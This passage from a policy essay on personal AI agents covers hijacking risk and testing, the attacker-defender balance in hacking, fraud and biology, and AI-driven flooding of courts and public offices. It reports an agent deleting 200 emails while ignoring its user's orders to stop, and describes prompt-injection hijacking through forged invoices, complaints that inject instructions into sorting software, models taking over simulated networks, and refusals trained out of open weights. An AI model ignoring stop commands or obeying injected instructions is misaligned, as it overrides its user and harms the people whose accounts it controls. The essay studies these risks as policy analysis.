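The advisory warns users not to rely only on chat instructions to limit an agent, because agents may not follow them consistently. It tells them to set limits in the app's settings instead. For example, according to the website Vucense, Meta's director of alignment, Summer Yue, described in February how her OpenClaw agent had deleted 200 emails while ignoring her repeated commands to stop. A permission that the email service enforces would still have applied, because it does not depend on the agent obeying a message.

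Singapore also tells users, "You remain responsible for how you use AI agents", and adds that the law may hold them liable for what their agents do. This is demanding advice to follow in practice, however courts would divide that liability.

Ordinary users can do some things to protect themselves. Nearly anyone can leave a bank account unconnected or choose one-time approval. But watching an agent browse defeats the purpose of having one, and Dziemian and colleagues think activity logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Ordinary users also could not have found the flaw in Muse's Mac app, which took a professional researcher to discover. Muse also encourages new users to give it more access by asking them to link personal data such as email and calendars when they first open it.

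According to The Korea Daily, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the risk far exceeds what personal precautions can handle and that companies and governments must take responsibility. He is right about what happens inside the product. A sensible division would let users decide which accounts to connect and hold the company responsible for what a hijacked agent does within those limits. Singapore's advice would then still be good, but it would not excuse the company.

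American standards could eventually set the company's side of that bargain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. NIST's clearest contribution so far is to measurement. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped build the benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5 and received the full data from the hijacking competition. However, NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

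### When an agent could hold a bank account

Suppose a well-made attack reaches a user's agent once a week, and society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that one of these attacks hijacks it. Then at most about 1 in 52,000 attacks can succeed, or roughly 0.002%. The rule of thumb used for the tracing trial puts the upper limit on the success rate at three divided by the number of attempts, if none succeed. By that rule, testers would need about 156,000 attempts without a single success to show that an agent is this secure. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the competition.

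The best published results fall far short of this. No attack worked against Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser tests, but the tests covered only 129 scenarios. By the statistical rule of three, the true share of such scenarios in which an attack works could be as high as 2.3% (3/129).

Size is only one requirement. The test should:

- attack the finished product, including its filters and approval prompts, because people do not use a bare model;
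- pay outside attackers and let them adapt, since fixed lists of attacks flatter the defence;
- require the agent to pay nearly all genuine bills correctly, so that it can't pass by refusing;
- start again after every major change of model;
- give a second group of volunteers the same forged invoices and no agent, because people who pay their own bills lose money to fraud too.

If the agents lost less money than the people did, that would be a strong argument for letting the agents make payments, even if some attacks still succeeded.

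Limits on the account would considerably reduce how resistant to manipulation the agent needs to be. With one attack a week and a success rate of 0.2%, an agent that can spend up to £5,000 per hijack loses its user £520 a year on average. If the bank caps the agent at £100, the average loss falls to £10.40, or £104 if the true success rate is ten times higher. The bank could also allow payments only to payees that the user has saved in the bank's own app, which would make most thefts pointless. An account with both limits looks reasonable now for an agent built on one of the most resistant models, but unlimited access to a current account does not. For agents built on the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's tracker, even the limited account would be a bad idea.

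## Does wide access help attackers more than defenders?

A spending limit protects the owner of a hijacked agent, but it does not stop an owner who wants to do harm. People who favour wide access to capable agents expect defenders to benefit more than malicious owners, while people who favour restricting dangerous abilities expect the reverse. Security scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The balance differs between hacking, fraud and biological weapons, and it can change within each field as both sides get better tools.

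### Why the advantage can change hands

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more, whereas most writers treat it as a fixed property of a technology. For example, a country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because the enemy can go around the wall. If both countries double their spending, the defender can wall off the whole border, and the attacker's larger army may achieve less than the smaller one did.

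Their model of hacking works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws that nobody has found. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. For A and D up to N, the attacker can expect to end up with:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The table assumes a program with ten flaws and equal effort by both sides, measured in flaws found. The last column changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that a flaw is closed once the defender finds it, because in practice somebody has to repair it.

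| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws if owners repair all that defenders find | Usable flaws if owners repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and then help defenders. If defenders fix only half the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining however good the tools get. So a society could give everyone excellent bug-finding agents and never reach the stage where defenders benefit, if hospitals and water companies don't install the fixes.

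The formula also measures how much a head start matters. An attacker who finds five flaws can use four of them against a defender who has found two, but only one against a defender who has found eight.

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers and defenders with similar automated tools may find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. This is a good argument for wide access, since a small firm that runs the same model as criminals will probably find the same flaws. But the argument holds only if the firm runs the model and programmers don't add new flaws faster than the tools remove old ones.

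In some contests, the defender may never gain the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. If each interceptor works 90% of the time and every missile faces one, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten, however many interceptors the ship carries. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors the way a software developer can close every hole in a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and pathogens for later work, but mass fraud looks more like the missile case. A filter that stops 99% of scam messages lets through ten in a thousand and a hundred in ten thousand, and a person who ignored one scam can still fall for the next.

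### Cyber: fast discovery, slow repair

The British government's AI Security Institute tests how well models attack computer systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February, the institute estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than both trends predicted and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly.

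AISI also builds small simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over from an initial foothold. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI thinks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. These networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a well-run bank. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of how agents perform against real companies, since they got into the company's live systems before it contained them.

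The same skills help defenders. In July, AISI used several models to look for flaws in its own research platform, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The attack chained five steps, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost under £150 in model use. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, the finalists' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and wrote working repairs for 43 of them, in about 45 minutes on average.

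Installing a fix takes far longer than writing one. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that owners fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws it examined in internet-facing equipment, such as office firewalls, during the year. The median fix took 32 days. That is close to the last column of the table. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, so equipment that nobody has updated becomes easier to attack.

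Counts of real attacks are harder to interpret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But in the government's survey, the share of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack fell from 50% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Serious attacks may have risen while common ones fell, or businesses may have become worse at noticing them. Neither source separates attacks that used AI from the rest, and both predate the models that did best in AISI's tests.

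Better tools probably already help defenders of software that updates itself, such as phone operating systems and web browsers, and help attackers against equipment that people repair late or never. Wide access would increase that difference.

### Fraud: large losses and a weak link to AI

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, 25% more than in 2023. The number of reports hardly changed, at about 2.6 million, but 38% of those who reported a fraud had lost money, up from 27% a year earlier. The FBI, which counts internet crime separately, recorded losses of $16.6 billion, up by a third.

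British losses did not rise in the same way. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, put thefts through payment fraud at about £1.17 billion in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Criminals could use the same chatbots against people in both countries, so the difference is probably due more to payment rules and bank checks than to AI. The comparison is loose, because the American figures come from victims' reports and the British ones from banks.

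These losses all came before Muse, Spark or dots existed, so they are only a baseline. Figures for 2026 will include the first few months in which millions of people had an agent. Agents could change fraud by removing its main limit, the time a criminal spends talking to each victim. A gang that once ran twenty conversations a day could run thousands and reply patiently to hesitant victims at any hour.

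AISI has developed a way to measure how much text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. These tests can compare models, but they can't predict losses, which also depend on whether a bank delays the transfer. A bank sees millions of payments, so it can spot an account that suddenly receives money from forty strangers, which a customer looking at one convincing message can't do. Defence against fraud therefore relies heavily on institutions, and making banks pay for the fraud they let through helps more than giving every customer an agent.

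### Biology: one good trial of old models

The best evidence on whether AI helps amateurs in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a working lab. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that isn't known to cause disease.

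Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

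The partial results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without it. In an analysis added after the main one, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Anthropic's own measurements from the same period suggested a doubling or tripling in some areas, which overlaps with the upper part of that range.

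The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last weeks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. They report that models from 2026 are more accurate. Many people had attributed the trial's result to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the feel for the work that a person gets only by doing it. Better models would help little if that were the whole obstacle, but if bad advice was a large part of it, the obstacle shrinks as models become more accurate.

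Other tests point the same way, though they did not involve lab work. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the newest models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented computer tasks, with mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This is consistent with a gain of perhaps 1.4-fold in carrying out tasks, since a person with a good plan can still contaminate a sample.

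An agent might also help in ways the trial could not measure. Participants in the trial typed questions into chatbots, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can help less experienced researchers use specialised biological software that once required training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built around the models.

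So the trial doesn't strongly support either side. Supporters of wide access can fairly point out that the most careful experiment found no clear increase in completed work, but it didn't show that AI was harmless, even for the models of 2025.

### How long a head start lasts

Staged access gives defenders extra time only until anyone can download an equally capable model. In May, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index.

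The true gap between open and closed models may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. AISI ran its own tasks, so that correction may not apply to its figure. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, well below the newest closed models. Progress is also uneven, and AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

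If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind, an equivalent of April's model would arrive between August and November. Anthropic's first partners would have had those four to seven months to look for flaws. An independent researcher, who could first apply for a model of this kind in October, would have had a few weeks or no time at all. The hypothetical timetable for office software, in which defenders finished repairs in month 8, would also be too slow, because criminals would have the ability one to four months before the last repair.

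Price won't slow the spread much. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Built-in refusals won't slow it much either, since a user with the weights can often train them away, and nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. In October, AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might restore the dangerous ability.

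Both sides can use these numbers, because a short lag means that restriction achieves less but also that each month of restriction is worth more to a defender who is still installing repairs. The two sides disagree about open-weight release itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, and that Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The repair figures above support Papadatos's point about hospitals, but Delangue is right that a company under attack at night may need a model that no provider can switch off or restrict.

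AISI's results cover hacking only, and the institute warns against applying them to other abilities. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

### Harms that somebody can repair

Whether wide access is worth its risks depends partly on what happens after an attack succeeds. Much of the damage from fraud can be repaired. British banks returned about 60% of what customers lost in 2024 to scams that tricked them into sending money, and since October of that year they have had to refund most such victims up to £85,000. These refunds shift the loss to firms that can afford it and have the means to prevent the next one. Software can also be repaired, and a flaw normally stays fixed once it has been corrected.

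The division between fields is not neat. A refund can't undo the theft of a clinic's records, and an attack that shuts down a hospital's machines can kill patients. Scam victims sometimes lose their homes before a bank acts. Within hacking, the case for restraint is therefore strongest for tools aimed at equipment that lives depend on, which is roughly where Anthropic and OpenAI have set their strictest tiers.

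The harm from an engineered epidemic can't be refunded or quickly repaired. The evidence that AI helps amateurs is weakest in biology, but being wrong there would do the most harm. A cautious person would therefore keep the biology filters even though the trial found no clear effect, and could consistently oppose similar filters on ordinary security work.

Restricting access can also cause irreparable harm. If an AI's refusal stops a hospital technician from finding a security flaw that a criminal later exploits, a patient could die as a result. People rarely count such cases, because nobody can identify which attacks a better tool would have prevented. This objection is weaker in biology, where few legitimate users need step-by-step help with a dangerous virus, and those who do usually work for an institution that can vouch for them.

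### What would change minds

A larger repeat of the novice trial would do the most to settle the biological question. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. One group should use only the internet, a second should use agents built on current models with filters off, as before, and a third should use the public versions with filters on. If the uncertainty interval for the ratio of the second group's success rate to the first's lay wholly above 2, unfiltered release would be hard to defend. If it lay between, say, 0.8 and 1.3, expensive filters would be hard to defend, at least for novices, but the trial would not show how much agents might help trained biologists.

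For hacking, the useful figure is the share of AI-found flaws that owners have repaired by the time an open-weight model can find them. Anthropic and its partners could publish that share each month without naming the flaws. If it reached 90%, supporters of staged access could show that a head start works, and critics who call it a pointless delay would have a weaker case. If it stayed near half, advocates of restriction would need to explain what the delay had achieved, and advocates of defence would need to explain who will pay to repair the remaining flaws.

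Attack records could test the prediction more directly. When an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one, investigators could compare the six months before with the six months after, counting break-ins through slowly repaired equipment separately from break-ins through software that updates itself. A rise only in break-ins through slowly repaired equipment would support Papadatos. If neither kind rose after a year in which anyone could download a model with the same ability, that would be strong evidence for Delangue's side.

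Banks already know which customers lose money to fraud, and with permission they could record whether a scam involved an agent or its victim used one. If losses grew no faster among agent users than among similar customers without agents, that would count against restricting ordinary agents to prevent fraud. Learning what the criminals were using would take a separate inquiry.

These results will go out of date. The novice trial was published in February 2026, six months after it ended, and by then the models its participants had used were no longer the best on sale. Hong and colleagues conclude that policy on biological risk has to rest on continuous testing of people using AI in real laboratories. That would require funding each trial before the previous one is published.

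## Can courts and public offices handle what agents produce?

Most people who use a chatbot to write to their council are complaining about something like a missed bin collection, a refused benefit or a dismissal they think unfair. They are not attackers, so neither staged access nor better security would reduce the number of letters. Public offices have to answer every complaint, valid or not, usually with the staff they already have.

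### Effort as a filter

Until recently, someone who wanted to challenge a parking fine had to find the right office, learn the rules and write a letter. Many people gave up along the way, which kept the number of letters down. A chatbot can now write the letter in minutes with almost no work from the sender, but an official still has to read it, check the laws it cites and reply. If the letter is ten times longer than before, the official has more work to do.

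In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a public service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases, each attributed to AI by an official or a reputable outside source. Some German social courts, for example, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages.

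Schmitz and colleagues count chatbots as agents, and in nearly all their cases people used AI to write the text and handled the rest by hand. A personal agent could remove more of the effort by noticing that its user qualifies for a benefit, filling in the form, tracking the deadline and appealing a refusal. Schmitz and colleagues therefore see the greatest near-term risk in services that offer a lot of money and are hard to apply to, such as courts and tax offices. Many of these services never needed to limit the length or number of submissions, because the difficulty of applying kept most people away.

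### A queue that keeps growing

The table below describes an invented complaints office whose staff can spend 1,100 hours a month on complaints. At first the office receives 1,000 complaints a month and each takes an hour, so the staff keep up. The 28% rise comes from British employment tribunals, and all the other numbers are made up.

| Invented case | Complaints a month | Hours for each | Hours of work a month | Waiting after a year | Wait for a new complaint |
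|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| 28% more complaints | 1,280 | 1 | 1,280 | 2,160 | 2.0 months |
| Longer complaints | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 3,200 | 4.4 months |
| Both | 1,280 | 1.5 | 1,920 | 6,560 | 8.9 months |

Longer complaints slow down every case, including those that people would have sent anyway. Because the increases in number and length multiply, the combined backlog is larger than the sum of the backlogs each would cause alone. The office would need about 75% more staff hours just to stop the queue from growing.

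### British councils, tribunals and MPs

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that British public bodies were struggling with letters written by chatbots. According to Media Drum World's account, a caseworker for a Labour MP said that half the emails her office received were "some form of AI". Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that complaints used to be about two pages long, that most are now around ten times that, and that the longest she knows of was 200 pages. Some complaints cited foreign statutes or cases that never existed.

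These are estimates by experienced people, and nobody has checked them against a count. The counts that exist show less dramatic changes. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information (FOI) requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5% more than in its previous peak year, 2023–24. Any extra burden there probably comes more from long requests and appeals than from the number of requests.

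The rise is much larger in employment tribunals. Single claims, which one worker brings alone, reached 14,000 between April and June 2026, up 28% on a year earlier, and 70,000 cases were open at the end of June. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026) gives official figures for the whole of 2025–26, when single claims rose by 39% and tribunals closed 12% fewer cases. The drop in closures would have lengthened the queue even if no worker had used a chatbot, and the published figures do not record which workers did.

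For *Generative complaints*, the journalist Martin Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to get monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies. He found a broad upward trend over three years, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed the role of AI. He calls the evidence for it "circumstantial and anecdotal", though he would be surprised if AI played no part. Changes at individual services can also have local causes. For example, complaints to the Pensions Ombudsman collapsed and then jumped in 2023 because its online form had been out of use.

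### American lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts offer better evidence because their records show whether each person had a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise is concentrated in cases that depend on telling a clear story in writing, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and is essentially absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise. By mid-2025, the number of filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above the pre-AI average.

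Cohen-Sasson (2026) adds in *The New Pro Se* that the average number of such cases filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423 after ChatGPT's release, while cases brought by lawyers fell slightly. The share had been almost flat, then began to climb by about three percentage points a year, with no sudden jump in late 2022, as one would expect if people gradually learned to use a new tool.

Other changes since 2022 could have had the same effect, so *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group, because they file many cases without lawyers but rarely have access to a chatbot. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. A general change in the courts is therefore an unlikely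 explanation, but changes that affected only people outside prison, such as more disputes over consumer debt, could still explain the rise.

Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but their court findings do not depend on those tests.

Researchers have also looked for AI-written text in the documents themselves. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 federal complaints and flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson used a different method on civil rights and similar complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. After subtracting the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that his method flagged, he estimated that 13.9% of the complaints not written on a court form were drafted with AI.

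The extra 2,271 cases a quarter make up about 35% of all recent self-represented cases. If nobody behind the 13.9% would have sued without AI, and the same share applied to every type of case, AI drafting would explain about two fifths of the increase. The rest could come from people who took a chatbot's advice but wrote in their own words, AI-drafted text that the detector missed, or causes unrelated to AI.

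Detectors are an unreliable basis for anything more exact. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that they flag non-native speakers' writing too often and miss paraphrased text. Shah and Levy's detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which largely answers the first objection for their sample but doesn't show that the detector catches paraphrased text.

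A Stanford team ran into the same problem in state courts, which handle most American litigation. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from the university's AI institute, HAI, reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated their tools on filings that judges had criticised for citing fictitious cases, where someone had almost certainly used AI. With that method they found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection. The Stanford study can't show how many of the people who used AI would have sued without it.

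Judges differ about the effect on their work. In Law360, the chief federal judge in New Jersey says self-represented filings by non-prisoners rose by more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026, with no extra judges or staff. A state judge in Washington now receives ten motions where she once received one or two. Such filings have also doubled since 2019 in the federal court in Washington, D.C. But the chief judge there has not noticed a significant increase on his own docket, and he finds the documents somewhat more coherent than before.

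### Complaints about banks and credit reports

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards people's complaints to financial companies, has some of the largest complaint counts. Its annual reports list about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, claims that complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026 because of AI, but gives no starting date or count.

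Most of these complaints concern credit reports, and credit-repair firms were sending template letters in bulk long before ChatGPT. Rosenbaum cites an American study that found signs of AI text in 18% of complaints to the bureau. If that share applied to all 3.2 million complaints in 2024, AI helped write about 580,000 of them, well under half of that year's increase of 1.5 million. AI is probably one cause of the rise, but these figures don't show that it is the only one.

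### Claims that people could not make before

A longer queue may mean that a service has started to reach people it used to miss. Arbel (2025) notes in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that people never pursue most of their legal claims because doing so is too expensive or difficult. He thinks AI could bring many more of these claims to court, but that justice might then get worse because judges would have less time for each case. A New York City law promises free lawyers to poor tenants facing eviction, yet up to half of them still come to court without one, according to a legal aid lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. A tenant without a lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a letter would otherwise have sent none.

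So far, AI has not clearly helped people win lawsuits. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints he flagged as AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints were no more likely to win, contained many more legal citations, and came more often from people suing for the first time. A federal judge told Law360 that some plaintiffs can't tell a good argument from a bad one, so they submit AI-written replies that explain why their own case should fail.

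The gap does not mean that AI harmed these plaintiffs' cases. Some of them probably had weak claims that they would have dropped without AI, and others had good claims that they could not have written down without it. Timing may also exaggerate the gap, because AI use has grown every year, so the flagged complaints are probably newer, and courts dismiss bad cases sooner than they decide good ones. Shah and Levy corrected for this kind of bias in their own data and found little change in the quality of self-represented cases.

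If 1,000 people file complaints they would never have written without AI, and judges dismiss 61.1% of them, 389 people get further than they otherwise would have, but judges still have to deal with all 1,000 complaints.

Claims written with AI do better when they go to a company that can decide to pay. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than a million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that people who used a language model were more likely to get some relief from the firm. Their experiments suggested that clearer and more persuasive writing was part of the reason. A court has to apply rules on evidence and time limits, however well a claim is written.

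### Remedies and whom they shut out

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates FOI as well as data protection in Britain, has ruled out the simplest remedy, ignoring letters that look AI-written. It announced its position in May with *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). Under the guidance itself, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, an authority must answer a valid request even if a chatbot wrote it and cited cases that do not exist. The authority may correct the mistakes, ask what the person wants, and help to narrow a request that would cost too much. It may refuse requests that are excessively burdensome, repeat earlier ones, are meant only to disrupt its work or form part of a mass campaign.

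The ICO therefore judges a request by its effect on the authority, not by the tool used to write it. This is sensible because no detector is reliable enough to justify denying someone a legal right. But it gives officials no extra time. The legal cost limit covers the hours they spend finding information, but not the hours they spend working out what the sender of a 20-page letter wants.

Other remedies do reduce the work, and nearly all of them exclude somebody.

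| Remedy | What it does to the queue | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Length limits | Cut reading time but not the number of complaints | People with complicated cases, or who struggle to be brief without AI |
| Structured forms | Show what the sender wants and can reject misdirected complaints | People whose problem fits none of the boxes, or who are not online |
| Fees | Cut the number of complaints | Poor people, including those with good claims |
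| Identity checks | Stop one person from sending hundreds under false names | People without documents, or who fear retaliation |
| AI sorting | Cuts reading time | People with unusual cases that the software misreads |
| More staff | Shortens the queue directly | Nobody, though another service may lose the money |
| Simpler law | Removes the need for some complaints | Perhaps people whom a detailed exception used to protect |

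British ombudsmen have begun by limiting the length of complaints and the use of attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. This is probably the mildest restriction, since an agent can shorten a complaint as easily as it lengthened it. In the invented office, a limit that brought each complaint back to an hour of work would cut the backlog after a year from 6,560 to 2,160, but the queue would still grow.

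Fees reduce the number of claims faster but do more damage. A person who sues in an English civil court already pays between £35 and £10,000, depending on the amount claimed, and National Law Review describes this as a potentially effective filter. British employment tribunals began charging fees of up to £1,200 in 2013. The number of claims fell by about two thirds, and in 2017 the Supreme Court struck the fees down because they prevented access to justice. The court also noted that a smaller share of claims succeeded once fees were introduced, so the fees had not mainly deterred weak claims.

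The invented office shows why a modest fee would not be enough. If each complaint takes 90 minutes, its staff can handle about 733 of the 1,280 they receive each month. Even if a fee deterred all 280 new complainants, another 267 people who would have complained before AI existed would have to give up for the staff to keep up.

Identity checks would let an office cap the number of requests from each person, and Schmitz and colleagues want governments to add them to the most exposed services. The checks could use the credentials already proposed for tracing agents to their owners. However, a cap would not limit the length of each request, and people can lose access to a service if an identity check is the only way to get it, as happened in India when failed checks left people without their rations.

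Governments in the 84 cases chose AI sorting more often than any other remedy. They chose it in 21 cases, mostly for a single step such as summarising public comments. The invented office would need software that cut the average handling time from 90 minutes to about 52. The ICO thinks AI could help authorities sort FOI requests and find documents. England's local government ombudsman (LGSCO) already has a chatbot that tells people whether LGSCO can investigate their complaint. LGSCO says the chatbot makes no decisions and people can complain whatever it tells them.

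Software that goes further would be subject to laws in many countries that limit decisions made without a person, and a complainant could use prompt injection to get a letter marked urgent.

Courts and public offices could add staff without excluding anyone, but British councils get no extra money when complaints rise, and only Congress can create federal judgeships. Simplifying the law would take even longer. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a tool that searched 500 million words of American state law for outdated reporting requirements. Removing those requirements would free officials' time but would not simplify a benefits claim. The biggest saving would come from services that need no claim, such as automatic payments to people an office already knows are eligible.

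Offices can also answer many people at once. The British charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes FOI requests and replies. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that each published answer reduces the need for duplicate requests, and that the same approach could apply to MPs' casework and complaints. If forty residents report the same missed bin round, a council could fix the round and send all of them the same reply. An MP's office in Scotland has taken the harsher step of not answering automated campaign emails, so that it has time for individual constituents.

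### Race or balance

The system could remain stable if both the public and the offices they deal with use AI. For example, a man's agent writes a 20-page complaint, the council's software summarises it in one page, and an official reads that page and decides. This is wasteful, but it works as long as the summary keeps the point that matters and the official doesn't have to spend more time on each decision.

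Sorting letters with software turns into a race if agents adapt to the software. Suppose the council's program gives priority to letters that mention a health risk. Agents will start to mention one, honest people will have to do the same to keep their place in the queue, and the council will tighten its checks. The Decoder reports that Shah and Levy consider such an "arms race" one likely consequence of AI in the courts.

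The queue could also stabilise in a worse way. As the wait grows, some people stop complaining, until the number of new complaints matches what the staff can handle. Waiting then limits demand, as the effort of writing a complaint once did. But an agent can check on a case every day for nine months without bothering its user, so the wait would mostly discourage people without agents. It would also hurt anyone who needs a quick answer, such as a dismissed worker who can't pay the rent.

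Rules that limit filings can remove much of the reason for agents to compete by filing more. A person can file only one tax return a year, so an agent gains nothing by filing extra ones. Similarly, a court could require a judge's permission for a third motion in a simple case, with exceptions for emergencies.

Offices could easily keep records that show whether they and complainants have reached a balance or are in a race. They would need the staff time, pages and follow-up letters for each case, and the share of complaints they uphold. If staff time per case falls after an office introduces AI sorting, and complaints don't get longer, the two sides have probably reached a balance. If pages and follow-ups keep rising until staff time is back where it started, they are in a race. The share upheld shows whether the extra complaints have merit.

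British employment tribunals should soon add an optional question to the claim form about whether the worker used AI. In January 2027 a new law will remove the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal and shorten the time someone must have worked before claiming. Both changes will probably bring more claims, and after that nobody will be able to isolate the effect of AI by counting claims. Answers collected before then would give the Ministry of Justice at least a rough baseline.

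Ombudsmen who are already introducing length limits could test them by randomly assigning people, for a few months, to either a free-text page or a form with a 500-word limit. They could then compare staff time, upheld complaints and abandoned complaints. With about 1,800 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in abandoned complaints from 10% to 13%. Ombudsmen should also compare the two groups by age, disability and first language, because a form could save staff time by driving away the people who most need help.

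## Can an agent represent a citizen faithfully in politics?

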